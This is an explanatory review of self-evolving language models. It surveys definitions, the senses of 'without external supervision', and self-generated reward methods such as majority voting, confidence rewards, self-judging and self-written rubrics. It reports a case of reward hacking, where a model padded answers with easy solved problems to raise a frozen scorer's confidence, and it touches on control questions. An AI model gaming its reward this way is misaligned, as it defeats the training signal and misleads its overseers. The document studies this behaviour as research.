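# Self-evolving language models: how a model can train itself without external supervision, and what that means for human oversight

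## What makes a language model self-evolving

A self-evolving language model keeps changing after its developers have built it, in response to the tasks it attempts, the answers it gives and the feedback it receives. These changes must last beyond the task that prompted them and aim to improve later performance. Most language models stay the same after release, however many questions they answer.

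A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the network predicts each next word in an enormous body of text and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier, which judges whether an attempt is right, can be a person, a program that runs tests, another model or the model being trained.

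A model's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, including its instructions, the question and the conversation so far. Changing the context changes the answer without changing the weights, but the effect lasts only while that context is present. Many developers therefore surround the model with software that stores instructions, notes and tools between tasks and adds the relevant ones to the context when they are needed. A model that runs inside this software in a loop, taking actions and observing the results, is called an agent, and the software is called its harness or scaffold. The system's persistent state is everything that carries over from one task to the next, including the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of that state, which people can test, compare with later copies, or restore.

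### The four-phase cycle

*A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin et al., 2024) describes self-evolution as a loop with four phases. Round t begins with an objective Eᵗ, which pairs an ability with a direction, such as "reasoning" with "more accurate". In the first phase, experience acquisition, the model Mᵗ takes on tasks Tᵗ, produces solutions Yᵗ and receives feedback Fᵗ from its environment. The second phase, refinement, discards incorrect material and fixes imperfect material. In the third phase, the model learns from what is left, either through further training that changes its weights or through stored text that is added to its context. The fourth phase evaluates the new model, and the result determines the next objective, Eᵗ⁺¹.

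Suppose a model is training itself to get better at arithmetic word problems. It writes a thousand problems and tries each one eight times. A filter keeps the solutions on which at least six attempts agree, and fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to produce similar solutions. A test on new problems then shows that the model still makes mistakes with percentages, so the next round concentrates on them.

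The cycle describes the steps of the process but doesn't specify whether the model carries them out without human supervision. In Tao and colleagues' diagram, both the feedback and the final evaluation come from an environment outside the model. A company could use human graders in the second and fourth of the four phases, and the diagram would look the same.

### Three definitions, from loose to strict

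Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, compress the process into one line:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Here Π is the agent system before the update, which consists of one or more models, their contexts (prompts and memory), their tools, and the architecture that connects them. The trajectory τ is the record of what the agent observed and did on a task. The feedback r is a score or a piece of written criticism. The function f, the self-evolving strategy, takes all three and returns the new system Π′. Applying f after every task produces a sequence of systems Π₁, Π₂ and so on, and the designer aims to find the f that maximises total utility across the sequence of tasks. The total includes performance along the way, so a strategy that makes the agent much worse for fifty tasks before improving it loses utility on those fifty.

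Taken alone, the formula would admit almost anything, including an engineer who goes through the logs each evening and edits the prompt. Gao and colleagues add three criteria that do the excluding:

- Experience has to drive the update. The agent's trajectories, its self-generated data or feedback from the environment must be the cause, and the update must target the agent's own weaknesses. Mass-producing generic training data does not qualify.
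- The effect has to last and to change how the agent acts. Obeying an instruction for the length of one conversation does not qualify.
- The system needs some means of exploring or starting to learn on its own initiative, even if it also uses data that people collected beforehand.

Gao and colleagues allow the feedback r to be an external signal or an internal one, such as the model's confidence in its answer. They also don't use the criteria as a hard threshold. Both choices make the category very broad. Their survey ranges from "proto-evolution", such as repeated rounds of prompting with feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which a system diagnoses and reconfigures itself. They call evolution without any human intervention an aspiration rather than the norm.

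*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the second criterion more precise. It defines an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), the model's weights and its scaffold, and uses a separate symbol for the working state that the agent discards at the end of a task, such as half-finished plans and short-term notes. Only a change that the system commits to θ or Σ counts as self-improvement. The difference between the two matters for oversight. Scaffold edits are quick, and people can usually read and undo them, while weight updates cost more, take longer and affect the model's behaviour on every kind of task. Ren and colleagues let the update rule use the history of earlier versions as well as the latest one, so that a system can return to an older checkpoint when an update makes things worse.

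Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, defines self-evolution much more narrowly. The learning loop must run without human input once started, use experience from the current version of the agent, make lasting updates, and repeat for more than one cycle. The fifth condition, self-reference, requires the agent itself to do at least one of the following: choose the goals, supply the feedback or write the update.

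Jiang's examples include one system that fails this test and one that passes. SimpleVLA-RL trains a robot-control model on a fixed pool of tasks, a simulator determines whether each attempt succeeded, and a standard optimiser adjusts the weights. It learns without human help but fails because the model does none of the three jobs. VisPlay passes because its model poses questions about unlabelled images and scores its answers by a vote among them. The distinction matters because a great deal of current training consists of reinforcement learning on fixed question sets with known answers, which some earlier surveys count as self-evolution but Jiang does not.

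Yang's (2026) Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, defines such an AI even more ambitiously, as one that, once created, keeps improving itself "better than its human creators can improve it". Yang assumes an expensively pretrained system whose knowledge is stored in neural-network weights, and requires three properties. The system must keep adding knowledge to its weights without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities that often follows new training. It must generate its own training signal and gain more from it than from existing human-made signals. It must also choose its own learning algorithm.

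An agent that saves notes but never updates its weights can meet all three of Gao and colleagues' criteria and still fail Yang's first property. Yang does not present a system with all three properties, but studies each in its own chapter, with separate experiments and different rules about outside help. The thesis is best read as defining a goal, while Gao and colleagues describe existing systems.

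### Continual learning, distillation and recursive self-improvement

Continual learning (or lifelong learning) is the older study of how a model can learn one task after another and keep what it learned before. Its central difficulty is forgetting, which also affects any self-evolving system that updates its weights. In continual learning, as Gao and colleagues describe it, the model is given a sequence of tasks, whereas a self-evolving agent seeks out experience and assesses itself. The two categories overlap, and Gao and colleagues place several early methods in which a model trains on its own criticised output under lifelong learning.

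Distillation is training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. From the outside it can look the same as self-evolution, because in both cases the model trains on machine-written text and improves. In the first set of experiments in Yang's thesis, GPT-4 expanded a small collection of documents into a large synthetic one, and a weaker model learned the documents' contents from it. Yang then asked whether the improvement was genuine learning or only distillation from a better teacher.

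The next experiments did not use a stronger model as a teacher. Yang and collaborators trained a document generator on the pretraining text, used it to write new documents, and pretrained a model on both. They compared this model with one trained repeatedly on the original text, and with an "oracle" trained on 20 times as much unique text. Adding the generated documents produced about 43% of the oracle's gain in question-answering accuracy for a model with 3 billion parameters, and about 58% for one with 6 billion. This is good evidence that self-generated text can do more than pass on a stronger model's knowledge, although all of it derived from a human-written corpus.

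Self-distillation makes it even harder to say whether a model is self-evolving. The same weights serve as both teacher and student, but the teacher copy sees extra information, and the student learns to match its output word by word. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this the most closed training loop in routine use. How closed the loop is depends on what the teacher sees. A reference solution from a textbook, for example, brings in outside information even though the two copies are identical.

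Recursive self-improvement is the narrowest of the three terms and the one people use most loosely. It means improvement that also makes the system better at improving itself further. Jiang uses the term only for systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from the open-ended kind, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it. A model that trains on its own solutions for ten rounds with a fixed training procedure is self-evolving but not recursively self-improving.

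Actual systems can fall in between. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to an agent that edits the rules, skills and notes around its model while the model's weights stay fixed. The agent also rewrites the prompts that generate its edits, so it changes part of its own improvement procedure, but the test that accepts or rejects each edit stays as the designers wrote it. Most systems called self-evolving are far from fully recursive, and whether fully recursive ones could escape their designers' control is a separate debate.

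### From board games to language

The ambition to build machines that improve themselves is far older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its play based on results, and to I. J. Good's 1966 argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". They also describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules but relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules.

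In games, a program can learn without human supervision by playing against itself. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s. In 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players after learning partly from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned from self-play alone. Tao and colleagues treat the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero as the pattern for language models to follow.

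The second origin of self-evolving models is self-training, a technique developed for classifiers. A model labels unlabelled examples and is then trained as if these pseudo-labels were correct. By 2023 researchers had applied the idea to PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*). The two lines of research have since merged. Self-rewarding models, which judge their own responses, appeared in 2024. R-Zero, in which a model proposes questions, attempts them and learns from its own verification signals, followed in 2025. The field has grown quickly since then. Of the 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 that Chen and colleagues collected, 74% date from 2026.

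The analogy with AlphaZero is flawed, though, because fixed rules written by people determined the result of every game it played, exactly and automatically. A request to summarise a contract or diagnose a fault comes with no such rules for judging the answer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes AlphaZero as learning "without external supervision", which is fair if supervision means only human games or advice.

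### Five senses of "without external supervision"

Strictly defined, external supervision is any signal from outside the system about what is right. Researchers who claim to do without it usually use the term more narrowly. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), a method for turning plain language into spreadsheet formulas, is described as learning without external supervision, but the same sentence credits feedback from executing the formulas. Pang and colleagues also use the phrase in their title. Their model scores its own answers without human labels or a separately trained reward model, but the researchers supply the dataset of questions. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) states that "self" does not rule out teacher models, verifiers or reward models, as long as the improvement loop runs automatically.

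Zhang and colleagues describe *GUARD* as "reference-free", meaning that it never sees correct answers, hidden tests or official grading rubrics, but they note that this is not learning from zero supervision. They name four remaining sources of structure: task prompts written for a benchmark, public descriptions of the tools, the agent's own trajectories together with the visible state of the test environment, and a language model's judgement on each criterion.

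The phrase can refer to five separate claims about a system. The system may train without human labels, meaning that nobody marks its answers or writes example answers for it. It may train without a stronger model as a teacher or judge. It may train without a checking program, such as a code executor or a proof checker. It may take in no outside text, so that it writes even its own questions. It may pursue a goal that no person chose. The table applies these claims to five typical cases, and each cell gives what the system takes from outside.

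| Case | Human labels | Stronger model | Checking program | Outside text | Goal chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | None added | Sometimes, to filter the text | No | Yes, all of it | Yes |
| Model trained on its own majority vote | No | No | No | Yes, the questions | Yes |
| Self-play with a code executor | No | No | Yes | Little or none | Yes |
| Frozen model with a growing memory | No | Not necessarily | Often, in part | Yes, tasks and tool descriptions | Yes |
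| Model that studies a supplied library | No | Often, to rewrite the text | No | Yes, the library | Yes |

The table includes pretraining as a control. Pretraining needs no labels, because the next word of the text serves as the answer, and in that narrow sense most of the training behind every chatbot is "unsupervised". It is not self-evolution, however, because the text stays the same whatever the model does. Pretraining can also depend on other models. Yang, Xerri and colleagues cite FineWeb-Edu, a training dataset whose makers used a large Llama model's judgements to train a filter that scores web pages by educational value.

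Majority voting comes nearest to a closed loop, a training process in which every answer, score and label comes from the model being trained. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of training when the method gets only a base model and a set of prompts without answers. Even then, a list of well-posed questions gives the model outside information about which subjects matter and roughly how hard the problems should be.

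Self-play for coding replaces the list with an executor, a program that runs code. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a set-up in which a proposer writes a task with reference code, a validator accepts or rejects it, and a solver attempts the accepted tasks. The proposer and solver then learn from the rewards. Running code doesn't show whether a problem is interesting, but it always shows correctly what the code returns. The executor therefore provides high-quality external supervision, even though no human looks at the results. *ANCHOR* also adds a second outside source, a separate language model that supervises the loop.

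*GUARD* is a good example of using a frozen model. Before each task, the reviewing model turns the prompt and tool descriptions into a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. Afterwards, a sandbox (an isolated copy of the working environment) is used to check the criteria that a machine can verify exactly, such as whether a command ran without errors. The language model judges the rest. Because the verifier is partly a program and partly a model, describing it as having "no checking program" is only partly accurate.

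The library case is Yang's first experiment, which used 265 articles and books. GPT-4 wrote new passages about how the people, places and ideas in them relate. The learner's accuracy on questions about the articles and books kept rising with the amount of synthetic text, up to 455 million tokens (word fragments). Yang also tried a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as the writer. One could drop the stronger model this way, which would change that cell to "no". The outside text has to stay because the purpose is to learn it.

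Every row of the table includes some human contribution, and the last column always does, since people chose coding as the subject, or the benchmark, or the books. The table leaves out another human contribution, the starting weights, because every case shares it. Chen and colleagues describe "zero-data" self-play as starting from nothing but a base model, but that model has already learned from a large part of what humanity has written.

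Chen and colleagues instead sort the field by who validates an improvement. A person may review each change, a person may audit the outcomes of an automatic signal, or nobody may review anything. Nearly all of their 1,250 papers fall in the second group, and the group without human review is sparse in every category. They too call this last group "closed loop", but in a looser sense, because an answer key could score every attempt in such a system. Jiang's condition of autonomy also allows this. Answer keys, checkers and outside judges that people fixed before the first cycle count as part of the starting kit, so a system can consult a complete answer key at every step and still be autonomous.

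A system can therefore receive plenty of outside information with no human review, or learn only from its own votes while an engineer inspects every checkpoint. Outside information mainly affects how far the model can improve and how quickly its errors accumulate. Whether anyone notices when the changes go wrong depends on human review.

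## How a model grades its own answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. When no person, program or stronger model supplies one, it has to come from the model being trained. The four main methods are to count how often the model's answers agree, measure how confident it was while writing them, prompt it to judge them, and train it to write the criteria that a judge then applies.

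Most of the experiments below use the same training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, each response i gets a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences in reward within the group matter, so the model learns nothing from a question if every response gets the same reward. A self-generated reward can therefore be very inaccurate in absolute terms and still work, as long as it ranks the model's better responses to a question above its worse ones.

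### Agreement among samples

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned majority voting into a reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the very questions it will be tested on, though without their answers. For each question the model writes 64 responses and a short program extracts the final answers. The most frequent answer, ŷ, becomes the pseudo-label. A response with the final answer yᵢ earns

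R(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = ŷ, and 0 otherwise

and GRPO trains on 32 of the 64 responses. The model votes again each time it returns to a question, so the labels can change as the model does.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, which is about eight more problems solved. On MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the model did more than memorise the answers it had voted for.

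The low starting scores make these gains look larger than they are. The starting model had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. In a separate comparison, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 83.6% on MATH-500, almost the same as TTRL's 84.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore have been enough to produce much of the MATH-500 gain. The AIME result is better evidence for the method, since the instruction-tuned version scored only 16.7% and TTRL reached 43.3%.

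### What a majority vote can correct

Take a yes/no question that the model answers correctly with probability p, and draw three independent samples. The majority is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so voting raises accuracy from 60% per sample to 64.8%. At p = 0.4, it gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 35.2%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. With 101 samples instead of three, the two accuracies become roughly 98% and 2%.

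Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability at least ½ + γ, the chance of a wrong label from m votes is at most e^(−2mγ²). If it is right with probability at most ½ − γ, the chance of a wrong label is at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). More votes reduce sampling noise, but they don't help when the model favours the wrong answer. The votes can't reveal this error either, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Their method makes more cautious updates when the vote is split, which limits only the damage from sampling noise. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in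 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

The arithmetic above assumes that the model has the same 60% chance on every question. In practice its mistakes cluster, because a misconception in the weights affects most of the samples drawn from them. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A single sample is still right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote over three samples raises accuracy to 97.2% on the easy half but lowers it to 21.6% on the hard half, for an average of 59.4%, slightly worse than a single sample. If the model always repeated the same answer to a question, right or wrong, extra votes would change nothing.

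Training on majority-vote labels creates a feedback loop. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward, becomes more common in the next round, and then wins the vote by a larger margin. It proposes checking answers with a tool, which brings back an external verifier.

### Why wrong labels do less harm on open questions

On a yes/no question, a wrong label reverses every reward. On questions with many possible answers, a wrong label can still give many responses the correct reward, an effect that Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 7 and, out of ten responses, three give 12, one gives 7 and the other six each give a different wrong number. The vote picks 12, so the three responses with 12 wrongly receive 1 and the response with 7 wrongly receives 0, but the other six correctly receive 0.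 At the start of training on AIME, the vote matched the true answer on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right.

The 92% overstates how good the signal is. In the example, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the total push towards the answer 12 equals the total push away from the other seven responses, which include the correct one. GPQA may show the limits of relying on wrong answers to scatter. Its questions have only a few options each, so wrong answers can't vary much, and gains were small for all six models in the main comparison, from −1.4 to +4.9 points.

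It is harder to say how much the model learned beyond its first votes. Its final AIME score of 40.2% is close to the 37% of questions on which the initial vote was right, as one would expect if training mainly taught the model to give its majority answer every time. On AMC, an easier competition, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored over 20 points higher with a single response after training than with a majority vote before training. Copying the original votes cannot explain this, so the votes must have improved during training.

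Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, trained the 1.5B model on each level separately, and found that the model improved most where it was already capable. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. The average response on the easiest level also shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620, so the model partly learned to stop rambling and state an answer.

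Later methods change how votes become rewards. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that voting keeps only the winning answer and discards the rest of the distribution. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) labels an answer as right only when the consensus is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, replace the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

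R(yᵢ) = p(yᵢ)^γ × (length penalty)

Here p(yᵢ) is the share of samples that gave the same answer, and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how steeply the reward rises with agreement. An answer given by two of five samples therefore still receives some reward. The method improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images, by about 2 to 3 points on visual mathematics benchmarks. A graded reward gives a steadier signal, but a common wrong answer still receives a higher reward than a rare correct one.

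TTRL uses no labels, but people wrote its questions for competitions and made sure that each had one short answer. The program that extracts the answers depends on this format. TTRL also depends on the base model's earlier training, which has to make the model give the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

### Confidence as a reward

Voting only works when a program can tell whether two answers match. A language model can score any text by its confidence, because it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. If nearly all the probability falls on one token, the model is confident about what comes next.

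Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty as the only reward, in a method named Intuitor:

C(o) = −(1 / (|o| · |V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| · pᵢ(j))

In this formula |o| is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the probabilities become more uneven. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use negative entropy instead, in a method named RENT:

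R(o) = (1 / |o|) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j)

In a vocabulary of four words, if each word has a probability of 0.25, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy reward is −1.39. If one word has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and the entropy reward to −0.17. Entropy weights each word by its probability, so very unlikely words barely affect it. Self-certainty weights all words equally and rises mostly because the unlikely words have very low probabilities.

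Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems and tested it on separate ones, which makes their result easier to interpret than TTRL's. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500. Training with the true answers produced higher scores (82.6% and 63.6%), as did training on the model's own votes (82.0% and 63.6%). Intuitor did better than training with the true answers in programming, which was not part of the training. It raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the true answers lowered it to 8.5%.

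The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K because the training taught it to reply coherently to chat-style prompts, which the base model had answered with repetitive nonsense. The gain is too large to come from learning arithmetic, since a model can't learn that from its confidence in its own answers to a few thousand problems.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested for such effects with two controls. The first rewarded responses only for putting the answer in the right format, and the second rewarded them at random. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent, after training with each reward.

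| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
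| Negative entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Random rewards alone produced about a third of RENT's average gain. The rest seems to come from the confidence signal, most visibly on AIME, although a 16-point difference there amounts to only about five problems. Like TTRL, RENT trained the model on the test questions, except on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the format reward for three of the six models, and by a wide margin only for Mistral 7B.

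Several results suggest that confidence rewards mostly bring out abilities a model already has. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reported gains after ten training steps on a single unlabelled question, which is too little material to teach a model much mathematics. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one version of entropy minimisation changes no weights and only sharpens the model's probabilities as it answers.

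Confidence fails as a reward when the model can raise it without improving its answers. Zhao and colleagues produced this failure by scoring responses with a frozen copy of the original model. Around step 100, the model in training learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. The added text received a high confidence score, responses grew much longer, and accuracy collapsed. The model did not learn to do this when its current version, updated at every step, scored the responses. Unusually, the changing scorer was harder to exploit than the fixed one, at least over the length of these runs.

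The two teams got conflicting results with entropy rewards. Zhao and colleagues report that training collapsed when they replaced self-certainty with an entropy reward, whereas Prabhudesai and colleagues got their best results with one. This may be partly because Zhao's team started from base models in their main experiments, while Prabhudesai's started from instruction-tuned ones. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds more generally that training on self-generated rewards succeeds at first and later collapses, so the outcome depends on how long training runs.

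*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) combines confidence with voting. Its method, EMPO, groups responses with the same meaning into clusters and rewards each response according to the likelihood of its cluster. To limit gaming, it drops questions whose answers are nearly unanimous or too widely scattered. Such methods still rely on people to supply the questions. They also need a base model that is already more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and the reward does not check for this.

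### The model as its own judge

Probabilities measure how sure a model is, but people usually want to know whether an answer is helpful, clear or complete. Researchers can ask a model to judge these qualities directly. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write responses and to judge them.

In each round the model wrote four responses to every new prompt. It then received its own responses together with a five-point scale, which gave one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on. It scored each response three times, and the reward was the average:

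r(x, y) = (J₁ + J₂ + J₃) / 3, with each score J between 0 and 5

The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair, y⁺ and y⁻. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one by minimising

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the version from the start of the round, β sets how closely π must stay to π₀, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues produced three models in this way. The first learned from human-written responses and from example judgements that an earlier version of the model had generated. The second trained on 3,964 preference pairs judged by the first, and the third on 6,942 pairs judged by the second.

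On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44% over the three models. Some of this gain may reflect length, because the average response more than doubled in length and automatic judges tend to prefer longer text. In blind comparisons on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred the later models. Mathematics and reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% for the first model to 57.7% for the third.

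The most ambitious claim was that the model's judging improves along with its writing. Its judging did improve, but mostly because of human data. Before any training as a judge, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Training on 1,630 example judgements that the researchers had filtered for agreement with human rankings raised this to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added only three more points, to reach 81.7%.

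The training also relied on people and other models. The researchers supplied 3,200 human-written examples of good responses, a separate Llama 2 chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved checkpoints to decide when to stop training. A differently worded five-point scale cut the untrained judge's agreement with people from 65.1% to 26.6%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Continuous Self-Evolving Data Engineers*, extended self-judgement to the training data. In their method, LANCE, the model repeatedly scores each example from 0 to 10 against written principles such as clarity, usefulness and safety. If the average score is below 7, the model writes better examples on the same topic. Otherwise, it writes deliberately flawed answers to serve as the worse half of a preference pair. The average score of Qwen2-7B on six benchmarks rose from 64.60 to 68.24.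 Nearly all of that gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 61.0% to 82.1%, while the other five moved by less than a point each. LANCE starts from a small labelled dataset and a dataset of example reviews.

Other successors tried to improve how the model judges. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge a solution one step at a time, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. It also describes an approach in which the model judges its own judgements. Self-rewarding training can still involve help from another model. For example, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used a separate Llama 3 70B model to score the examples that teach its self-rewarding baseline to judge.

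A model's judgments of its own answers may add less information than the written scores suggest. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, represents the judge's score as log π(y|x), the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. Under that assumption, the score measures only the model's confidence in its response. A prompted judge can do better only if the instruction to evaluate leads the model to use knowledge that it did not use when it wrote the response.

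### Self-written scoring criteria

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, try to draw out that knowledge by splitting evaluation into two steps. For each question q, the model first writes a rubric r, a short list of weighted criteria. A separate judge J then scores the answer a against the rubric, and its score is the reward for answering:

R(a) = J(q, r, a), between 0 and 1

Qwen3-8B writes both the answers and the rubrics, using a different prompt for each. The judge is Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Its weights never change, so any improvement in the scores must come from better rubrics.

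The rubric author needs a reward too. A rubric is useful if it helps the judge to tell a better answer a⁺ from a worse one a⁻, so its reward is mostly the gap between their scores:

R(r) = 0.7 · [J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)] + 0.3 · F(r)

F(r) is 1 if a program can read the rubric's format and 0 otherwise. To make each pair, the method takes a current answer as a⁺ and an answer from a checkpoint 20 to 100 steps earlier as a⁻, assuming that training has improved the model. The model alternates between training as a writer for 50 steps and as a rubric author for 50. Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of making pairs. They describe a mixture of all three as the default, but their comparison of variants labels a different run as the main one, which made pairs only from current and earlier answers. That run scored 69.3%, and the mixture scored 67.8%.

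Contrasting new answers with those from earlier checkpoints saves resources, but it is also a weak point. If a round of training makes the answers worse, the method still labels the newer ones as better, and the rubric author is then rewarded for finding criteria that favour the worse answers. Any steady drift, such as towards longer answers, could become a criterion in the same way, and nothing inside the loop would correct either problem.

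In the reported runs, the trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and 67.5% when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote them. These figures do not show how much the model improved over its starting point. The differences also depend heavily on one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where the scores were 86.2%, 58.7% and 73.7%, in the same order. That benchmark accounts for about nine-tenths of the lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics. Most changes to the training settings moved the average by one or two points, about as much as the 1.8-point lead over the untrained model's rubrics.

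Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model trained to predict preferences, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge ranks the better response first. EvoLM's rubrics with the small judge scored 46.0%. Yet when Skywork-RM-V2 was used as the training reward, it produced the worst model of all, at 59.7%. Training pushes a model toward whatever raises its score, so a reward that is accurate on ordinary answers can fail on the unusual ones that training produces. Li and colleagues argue that rubrics which change with the model avoid this problem.

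The rubrics show how such a small judge can grade answers. One question asks for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model's rubric has five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer uses a correct method to find the maximum. The trained model's rubric puts 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144, so the judge can look for that number instead of having to follow the mathematics.

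But the rubric author now has to solve the problem. If it had put 140 in the rubric, the judge would have rewarded every response that gave 140. On questions like this, a rubric is a pseudo-label with the same weakness as a majority vote.

EvoLM uses no human labels and no stronger model during training. It does use about 271,000 prompts that other researchers collected, a format checker, and a judge that Alibaba had already trained. Replacing this judge with an even smaller 0.6-billion-parameter one lowered the average only from 69.3% to 67.9%, so the judge probably contributes little knowledge. Most of the knowledge comes from the earlier training of Qwen3-8B.

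### When grading is easier than answering

A model can learn from grading its own answers only if it grades more reliably than it answers. This is most likely when the question and answer contain everything needed to check the answer. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes a search, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Writing tasks with explicit rules are similar. One of EvoLM's prompts asks for exactly three paragraphs, each with the word "innovation" at least twice. Checking these rules requires no knowledge of the subject.

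Factual questions offer no such shortcut. Nothing in a date or a name shows whether it is right, so the judge must have learned the fact already. If the same weights produce both the answer and the grade, a fact the model learned incorrectly leads to a wrong answer and then to a passing grade for that answer. Long proofs fall in between. Each step may be easy to check, but finding a subtle gap can take as much skill as writing the proof.

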